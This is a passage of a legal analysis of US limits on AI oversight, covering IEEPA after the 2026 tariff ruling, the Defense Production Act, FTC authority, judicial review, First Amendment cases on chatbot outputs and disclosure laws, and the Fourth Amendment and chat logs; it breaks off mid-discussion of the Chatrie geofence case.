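Agencies keep some discretion. Congress can leave a choice to an agency with a word such as "appropriate", and a court then checks mainly that the agency stayed within the bounds of that choice and gave sensible reasons. Judges may also give weight to an agency's interpretation, especially one it adopted early and applied consistently. That preference weakens the Commerce Department's position in the dispute over access to AI models, because the department advised for 17 years that remote computing is not an export.

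Under the major questions doctrine, some justices require an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. The Court has refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt, or a duty to ensure safe workplaces as a power to require vaccination of 84 million people. The justices are more suspicious when an agency uses an old statute in an unprecedented way.

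The Constitution places a weak limit on how much power Congress may delegate to agencies. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. It rejected such a challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned fees that fund telephone and internet service. A company challenging an AI order would therefore have a better chance arguing that officials exceeded the power Congress gave them than arguing that the statute itself is unconstitutional for delegating too much.

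### The tariff ruling of February 2026

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Officials can then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In 2025 President Trump used the act to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

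All six justices in the majority relied on the statute's text. Its long list of verbs does not include "tax", and the government couldn't name any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The six disagreed about whether they also needed the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three resulting camps.

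| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, even to emergency statutes and to tariffs that affect foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to this kind of foreign-affairs power |

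Justices within each camp also disagree with one another. Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a safeguard for Congress's constitutional role, while Barrett regards it as ordinary interpretation with some common sense about what Congress would delegate. Thomas, in a separate dissent, would let Congress hand most of its powers, including the tariff power, to the president. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways.

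Only three justices, short of a majority, applied the doctrine to IEEPA. Roberts, one of the three, wrote that the government's proposed foreign-affairs exception made little sense "when it comes to tariffs", a power that belongs to Congress alone in peacetime. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations, some of which the president shares.

### What the president could order under IEEPA

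The Supreme Court's tariff ruling probably restrains AI orders less than its result suggests. The Court contrasted tariffs with the powers that IEEPA does list, which include prohibiting exports, and it declined to define the limits of the power to "regulate" imports. A president who declared an emergency over the theft of American AI and barred developers from serving three named Chinese laboratories would be using IEEPA much as earlier presidents did when they blocked diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone or banned dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process.

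Requiring every developer to get approval before releasing a model to Americans would be much harder to defend. IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and there is normally no such interest when an Ohio clinic buys access to an American model. The government could cite a developer's foreign shareholders, but on that theory IEEPA would reach most large American companies, and judges would be right to resist it. A fee on each new model would conflict with the tariff ruling if its purpose was to raise revenue.

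A worldwide ban on foreign users, like the one Commerce imposed on Anthropic under export law, falls somewhere in between. Its breadth and novelty would bother Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, but a challenger needs five votes, and justices who rely on the ordinary meaning of the text would have trouble explaining why "prohibit … exportation" doesn't cover a ban on exports. The challenger would first argue that nothing was exported. The best remaining argument is the exemption for informational materials.

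The ruling did little to limit the first step, declaring an emergency. The government argued that courts can't review that decision. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether drug trafficking and the other stated emergencies met the statutory standard. Roberts observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

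An administration that loses under one statute may still be able to pursue the same policy under another. Within hours of the decision, Trump imposed a 10 percent surcharge on most imports under the Trade Act of 1974. His new power was more limited, because that act caps such a surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends it. Officials who lost an AI case under IEEPA could likewise try export law, where the limits are harder to enforce in court.

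### The exemption for informational materials

The president may not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format or means of transmission. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Exceptions include espionage and some material that export controls already cover.

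The best test of the exemption for online services came in 2020, when the first Trump administration used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government argued that it was restricting business transactions, such as hosting and app-store downloads, and that any effect on videos was incidental. Two federal trial judges rejected this argument because the statute bars the government from even indirectly stopping people from exchanging videos, and cutting off the service would do that. People who made videos on the app, rather than TikTok itself, brought one of the cases. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before an appeals court ruled on the point, and Congress later passed a law about the app.

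The exemption for informational material may not cover a chatbot's answers, even though they are text or images. The Treasury office that runs sanctions programs has long read the exemption as covering only works that already exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. The government could also argue that a foreign customer is buying the use of a tool, and that the text is only its output.

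After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept the Treasury's reading, though the reading's age and consistency would help the government. The exemption's text does not distinguish between old and new works, and it gives the government little basis for blocking the Canadian lawyer's contract summary or the French tourist's question about a rash. Attack code is a harder case because it is literally information but also functions as a tool. A judge would probably look for an applicable exception before ruling that IEEPA protects its sale to a hostile army. An order limited to such outputs would be much more likely to survive in court than one covering a whole model.

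### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reporting duty

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer industry toward military needs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training runs, security and safety test results. The order didn't name the section of the Act it relied on, but *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce was demanding reports by late January 2024, months before it published a proposed rule.

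Critics' main public objections to using the Defense Production Act for AI oversight were that the act is about production rather than restriction and that AI is not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues consider both objections legally dubious. A duty to report doesn't restrict anything by itself, and the act's definition of "national defense" has grown over the years to include protecting critical infrastructure.

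Commerce has mostly used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for surveys that describe an industry at one moment, and it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead required companies to report "on an ongoing basis". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called this a survey, but said companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model, which is closer to permanent supervision. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected that collecting even ordinary industrial data in peacetime would intrude on business owners.

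Section 705 also allows the president to collect only what is necessary or appropriate to administer the act, including for studies of how well American industry can support national defense. A count of a company's chips plainly helps with such studies. The results of a test for whether a model will deceive its users are less clearly relevant, although officials could answer that they need them to judge whether a model is fit for defense work. The wording leaves much to the president's discretion, and the cost to a few rich companies is tiny compared with the billions at stake in the major questions cases. The reporting duty would probably have survived a challenge, more easily as a series of surveys than as a standing program.

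Nobody brought a legal challenge before Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the proposed rule never took effect. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act did not change. It applies to "any person", and only Biden's order limited the questions to the largest models. A future president could send the same questions to a company that fine-tunes a model for medical conversations, or to the clinic that uses it, if the answers had a plausible link to national defense. That would greatly widen oversight without new legislation, but section 705 would not let the government block a model's release.

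Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize government contracts and allocate scarce materials and services. Bullock and colleagues describe how officials could in theory use it to allocate AI chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. They think this is unlikely because it would be unprecedentedly aggressive and no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

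The act is now close to expiring. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding measure, moves the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the measure became law in early September. Trump was still using the act in late October, to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that don't expire, and section 705 is not among them. But section 705 grants its power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so officials might claim that power even after the act lapses. A company could reply that the two-year extension expires along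 with the rest of section 705.

One permanent section lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. If Congress does nothing by December 11, voluntary cooperation will have a firmer legal basis than compulsory reports.

A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act until September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would also limit Title I's powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The committee approved the bill 41 to 0, but it had no Senate companion in August. The new condition would make covert chip licensing somewhat harder, but presidents can easily declare an emergency, as the IEEPA emergencies show.

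### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The ban has no compute threshold and applies to companies throughout the AI supply chain, so the FTC can pursue a developer, a fine-tuner and an app company if each misleads its customers. It generally cannot enforce the ban against genuine nonprofits, which would include many hospitals.

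A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A clinic that advertised its app as being as accurate as a dermatologist would also need evidence for that claim.

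Unfairness has a stricter definition, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may consider public policy but may not make it the main basis for its decision. In 2023 the FTC used its unfairness authority against a deployer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

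These definitions leave the FTC poorly placed to license models. Releasing a model without asking the government does not mislead anyone, and the main victims of a cyberattack may not be consumers of the developer's products. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC was unlikely to use its powers for licensing but saw some potential for tracking what companies do, because the agency can order them to answer questions for an industry study. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

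The FTC can also investigate a single company. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The FTC was investigating whether the company had used unfair or deceptive data security practices, or had harmed people through false statements that ChatGPT made about them. It asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, and about how OpenAI tested and adjusted its models. Such a demand is not an accusation, but it shows that an ordinary consumer-protection inquiry can extend to how a frontier model is developed.

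Broken voluntary promises are a more natural target for the FTC, which has for decades treated a company's failure to keep its own published privacy policy as deception. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its model, and no auditor had, the case would be fairly simple. A case over the Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September would be harder, because they made those promises to the president. The FTC would have to show that a missed deadline for hiring an auditor was likely to mislead consumers and affect what they bought. The risk of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, which is a problem for a system that depends on voluntary promises.

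For a first offense, the FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and the company faces heavy fines if it breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 followed an alleged breach of a 2012 order.

How aggressively the FTC acts depends a good deal on who runs it. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a writing tool, on the theory that one of its features helped customers produce fake reviews. That theory would have made a toolmaker responsible for what customers might do. Two of the five commissioners dissented. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside the resulting order, finding that the original complaint had not established a violation. A later commission could try the theory again without new legislation.

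### Why the limits may go untested

A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside an action that is unlawful, poorly reasoned or procedurally defective. But Congress exempted the Commerce Department's functions under the export-control statute from most of that act, including its rules on public comment and court review. So a developer can't bring the ordinary claim that an export order was arbitrary. IEEPA has no equally broad exemption, which helps explain why importers could get their tariff case heard.

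Government action under IEEPA is harder to challenge in court because the government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about what a foreign army might do with a product. In the Anthropic case, the evidence might have been technical as well as secret. A judge would have had to decide whether a jailbreak was trivial without hearing the company's engineers respond to the government's full account.

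The time a court case takes matters even more. The Supreme Court heard the tariff cases on November 5, 2025, and decided them 107 days later, on February 20, 2026. That was only the last stage of an expedited case, and it lasted six times as long as the controls on Anthropic's models. The importers could wait because the tariffs stayed in place and they had money to recover, but a developer whose product is offline can't.

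Developers are also reluctant to sue because they need the government's goodwill afterward. Still, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the "supply chain risk" label did reach federal court. A company seems more likely to fight a lasting designation than an order it can negotiate away.

When the government withdraws an order, it can ask the court to dismiss a challenge to that order as moot, meaning that there is nothing left to decide. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit without waiting for such a request, though it might have had a decent reply. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the no-fly list and promised not to put him back on the basis of what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't do the same thing again. Commerce had made no such promise and had reserved the right to restore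 the controls. But Legion would have had to keep paying lawyers to argue about an order that no longer hurt it.

### Claims that a court could still hear

Even when an agency is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, courts will hear constitutional claims against it unless Congress has very clearly barred them. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee. The rule covers free-speech claims and claims under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law.

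A company may also claim that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, but the Supreme Court narrowed this route in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger must have no other adequate way to get judicial review and must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A strained reading of a vague word is not enough. The strongest such claim against the June letter would rest on section 4817 of the export statute, which bars controls on informational materials. The complaint about the skipped interagency process is weaker because it concerns a missing step rather than a prohibited act. A company that won on section 4817 might still lose because the letter also relies on the military intelligence rule.

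Due process gives companies more protection on the narrower matter of notice and reasons. The leading precedent is *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Obama had used a section of the Defense Production Act to order Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. That section bars courts from reviewing such presidential decisions, but a federal appeals court still heard the company's due-process claim. It held that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond, but not to the classified evidence.

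The June letter gave Anthropic little explanation and no formal chance to respond before it took effect, which looks inadequate under the reasoning in *Ralls*. The government could reply that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, so an export ban takes away no property. Anthropic could point to its existing contracts, but old case law supports the government's argument. The government could also argue that the matter was urgent. Courts let officials act first in a real emergency as long as a hearing follows soon, and they weigh the harm to the company and the risk of a mistake against the government's need for speed. Urgency would more easily excuse acting without a hearing on a Friday afternoon than going two weeks without holding one.

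Customers are in a worse position. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's approval for public funding, and residents who might have to move asked for a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that they had no constitutional right to one, because the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. The clinic that loses the model behind its app would probably have no right to a hearing either, nor would its patients.

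A developer that won a due process claim would get an explanation and a chance to rebut it, but might not get its product back. Officials could hold the hearing and reach the same decision, though they would have to put their unclassified reasons in writing so the company's engineers could check them.

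## Free-speech limits on AI oversight in the United States

The First Amendment bars the federal government and the states from abridging freedom of speech. It protects the right to speak, to stay silent and to receive what others say. It restrains only governments, so a company doesn't violate it by asking users for passports or training its model to refuse a question, unless officials forced the company to do so.

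The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Lower courts have to reason from cases about encryption software, social media feeds and pornography sites. Their conclusions may differ for the developer who publishes a model, the clinic that offers an app and the patient who asks a medical question.

### How strictly courts review a law

Whether a court upholds a law that burdens speech often depends on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for laws that require companies to disclose information. Courts also use the first two for restrictions on speech.

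| Test | Typical use | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on what someone says, or dictate it | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Restrictions on commercial speech, and many rules with a purpose unrelated to the message | The law directly advances a substantial interest and burdens no more speech than it needs to |
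| *Zauderer* review | Duties to disclose plain facts about a product or service | The facts are uncontroversial, related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome to disclose; most laws survive |

*Zauderer* was a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. Commercial speech mostly means advertising and other communication connected with a sale, though judges disagree about how far the category extends.

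Many AI rules regulate what a company does and so don't raise a free-speech issue. Examples include a duty to protect a model's weights from theft and a rule against letting a model break into someone else's database.

### Publishing code and weights

In the 1990s, Americans needed an export licence to post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no proper access to a court. The panel's opinion is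 famous, but it is not binding because the full court cancelled it by agreeing to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), a Sixth Circuit case that is still precedent, involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest, and indicated that intermediate scrutiny applied. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

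Someone who wants to publish a model's weights has a weaker free-speech claim than Bernstein did. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads a program. Researchers learn from studying and altering weights, so publishing them has some value as communication. But a licence requirement for weights that could help someone build a biological weapon would regulate what the weights can do, and would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. A ban on a paper explaining how to train such a model would be much harder to defend.

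The panel's concern about official discretion would still matter. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has required prompt decisions and prompt court review when officials license expression. A licensing scheme for open weights would be much safer from legal challenge if it had published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal.

### The developer's choices and the Colorado case

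In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts under its own content rules, and that a state can't override those choices to get what it considers a better balance of views.

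By that reasoning, a state probably couldn't order a developer to make its chatbot politically balanced. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, an essay from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, fine-tune a model, write its standing instructions and filter its answers. The comparison with *Moody* is strongest when a developer has a written policy on what its model should say, and much weaker when nobody at the company expected the answer. The *Moody* majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still expressing anything.

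xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, relied on *Moody* when it sued Colorado in April 2026. The state's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI argued that the law would force it to change Grok's training and answers to suit the state's views, compel it to speak about how it reduces bias, and burden users' right to receive information. It also cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create sites for same-sex weddings.

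The strength of this argument depends on what the law would change. If xAI had to alter what Grok tells an ordinary user about race or history, *Moody* would help its case a good deal. But the law covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions. A bank that refuses loans because of race is not publishing an opinion, and it shouldn't gain a free-speech defence by using software to produce the score.

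The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law. The department publicly presented it as an equal-protection case, arguing that the law made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Its complaint also alleged compelled speech, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*.

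No judge has decided whether the law was constitutional. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Colorado would not enforce the law, or any replacement passed in that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On May 14 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which relies mostly on giving people notice and takes effect on January 1, 2027. xAI must file its request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November. The suit added to the pressure on Colorado to narrow its oversight of deployers, but it has set no precedent on whether Grok's answers are speech.

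### Garcia and the doubt about outputs

The leading ruling on AI outputs comes from a suit by Megan Garcia against Character Technologies, which makes the app Character.AI. Garcia blames her 14-year-old son's suicide on his conversations with a character on the app. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. According to Courthouse News, it compared its app to an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, which earlier plaintiffs had blamed for suicides.

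Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) dates the ruling to May 21, 2025. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. Conway found that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, as Legal Newsline quotes the judge, and was "not prepared" to hold that they are. The Free Speech Center notes that this was Conway's view only "at this stage", and that Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges.

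There is a reasonable case for Judge Conway's doubt that chatbot output is speech, though FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was wrong. Speech normally comes from somebody who means to convey something. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences that the boy read, and a model has no constitutional rights of its own. A developer may also tell a court that it couldn't have foreseen a harmful answer, which would make it hard to claim such answers as its own message in another lawsuit.

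FIRE replies that if outputs aren't speech, officials would have wide latitude to dictate what chatbots say about politics. This is a serious worry, but users' right to receive information could address much of it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether foreign governments had any right to send the mail. A court could likewise protect the patient's access to an answer without deciding whether the app is a speaker.

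Even if outputs are speech, a deployer could still be liable for some harms. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a defective product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An app that tells a patient that a melanoma is harmless resembles both the book and the charts. A court that compared it to a chart could let the patient sue without giving the state power over what chatbots say in general.

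### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages, using IDs or records such as mortgage and employment data. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the law's burden on adults only incidental. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) notes that minors have no constitutional right to view pornography, and that laws restricting them on social media have fared worse in court.

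A law that required ID for every general-purpose chatbot would look more like the social media laws, since most of what people ask chatbots for is lawful for children too. It would also burden more adults. Arroyo cites an estimate that 7 million voting-age American citizens have no unexpired government photo ID, and argues that people speak less freely when they have to reveal who they are. Under *Paxton*, a state law would have a better chance of being upheld if it required an ID check only before sexual role-play.

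### Making developers publish a safety framework

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Recent Ninth Circuit decisions on similar duties in other industries suggest that some parts of SB 53 are more likely than others to survive a free-speech challenge.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested subjects. Writing those opinions into a company policy did not make them commercial speech, according to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges seemed willing to let a state require companies to disclose their existing policies. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*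 (2024), the court also blocked a requirement that companies assess the risk of their online services exposing children to harmful content.

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to make companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court held that two other duties probably violate the First Amendment: reporting the emissions of suppliers and customers, and publishing an assessment of climate-related financial risk. The risk reports would require predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The vote was 2–1, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the dissenting judge would also have blocked the emissions reports that the court allowed.

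This reasoning would protect SB 53's duty to disclose plain facts about a model. The framework requirement is more open to challenge because a developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, which means making predictions about a subject on which experts and politicians disagree. In the requirement's favor, the framework describes the company's own procedures, which resembles disclosing an existing policy, and the law doesn't tell a developer what conclusions to reach. If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would still have to show that nothing less burdensome would work.

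The judges in the California climate disclosure case suggested that the state could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring companies to report them. If a court said the same about AI, a state might replace a disclosure law with limits on what companies may build, so a successful lawsuit by people worried about overreach could lead to more intrusive oversight. The climate ruling also doesn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so similar disclosure duties could be lawful in some states but not others until the Supreme Court decides the question.

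The first direct test of AI disclosure requirements involves another California law, AB 2013, which has no compute threshold. It requires developers of any generative AI system publicly available to Californians to post a summary of its training data, covering twelve topics such as sources, size and whether the data includes personal information. xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal regarded the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

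Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, and thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the Ninth Circuit to use a relaxed standard. At the November 18 hearing, the judges seemed doubtful about xAI's case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

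### Forbidding a model to discuss a lawful subject

A state ban on models discussing a lawful medical treatment would remove information that patients and doctors are free to exchange in any other way. A safety framework, by contrast, adds a document to the public record without changing the model's answers. A court that accepted either the developer's right to speak or the patient's right to listen would apply strict scrutiny to the ban, and the state would very likely lose.

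Rules against dangerous instructions are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods. The government's interest in banning systems from giving users a working recipe for a biological weapon could be at least as strong, and few people have a lawful need for the recipe.

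Free-speech protection tends to increase as oversight moves from dangerous capabilities to ordinary use, because the government's interest gets weaker and the rules suppress more lawful speech. The assessments below are predictions that assume a court treats AI outputs as speech or recognises users' right to receive them.

| Rule | Lawful speech it would burden | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a model's weights from theft | None | No free-speech issue |
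| Get a licence before publishing weights that can help design a pathogen | Some research | Survives if officials have clear criteria and deadlines |
| Block working instructions for a biological weapon | Very little | Good chance of surviving even strict scrutiny |
| Check ID before anyone uses a general chatbot | Anonymous questions on every subject | Doubtful |
| Block discussion of a lawful medical treatment | The whole subject | Fails |

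California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, will test the middle of this range. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging minors to use drugs or kill themselves. FIRE objects more to other provisions, such as a ban on "excessive praise or flattery", and says that developers would have to guess which sentences break the law. That objection is persuasive for flattery, which has no clear boundary, but weaker for the ban on claiming to be human, because that claim is false. The law also limits use by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day. These limits apply whatever the chatbot says, so a court might review them less strictly.

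Minnesota targeted a narrower use, banning "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. The judge did not assess the free-speech claim, and xAI has appealed.

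### Informal pressure

Officials can also suppress speech by pressuring a company that carries it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be more lenient about insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go forward. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not coerce a company into punishing or suppressing speech for them. Judges consider the official's words and power over the company, whether there was a threat and how the company understood it.

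The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners has some of these features. Officials had power over the company, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The June executive order was labeled voluntary, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because Vullo's published guidance to insurers was also formally only advice. But *Vullo* is about suppressing speech, and officials said they were worried about hacking. If that was the real reason, the case helps OpenAI very little. It would apply much more clearly if officials delayed a model until the developer changed the model's answers about the president.

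Disclosure laws can also pressure companies. FIRE (2024) argued in *X Corp.* that California's reporting law was meant to make social media companies change their moderation policies. xAI made a similar claim about AB 2013, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text suggesting that the state wanted to influence Grok's answers.

Customers would struggle to use *Vullo*. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. A clinic that lost access to a model, or to some of its answers, would have a similar problem. Because the August framework is unpublished, the clinic might never learn that officials had asked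 for anything.

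## Privacy limits on monitoring users in the United States and Europe

Privacy law limits officials' access to people's conversations with chatbots. In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to believe the evidence is in the place to be searched. The European Union relies on its Charter of Fundamental Rights and on data protection law, which binds companies as well as governments.

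### When the police need a warrant for a chat log

Fourth Amendment protection has traditionally ended when a person gives information to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips that the bank kept. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the phone numbers a person dials. Applied literally, this "third-party doctrine" would leave every chatbot conversation unprotected, because the company running the chatbot receives every word.

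*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for the location records that phone companies collect when phones connect to cell towers. The Court reasoned that these records reveal far more about a person than cheques do, and that people don't really choose to share them, since it is hard to take part in modern life without a phone.

The Supreme Court widened the exception on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to search its Location History records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. Officers chose nine to examine more closely, then had Google name three, including Okello Chatrie.

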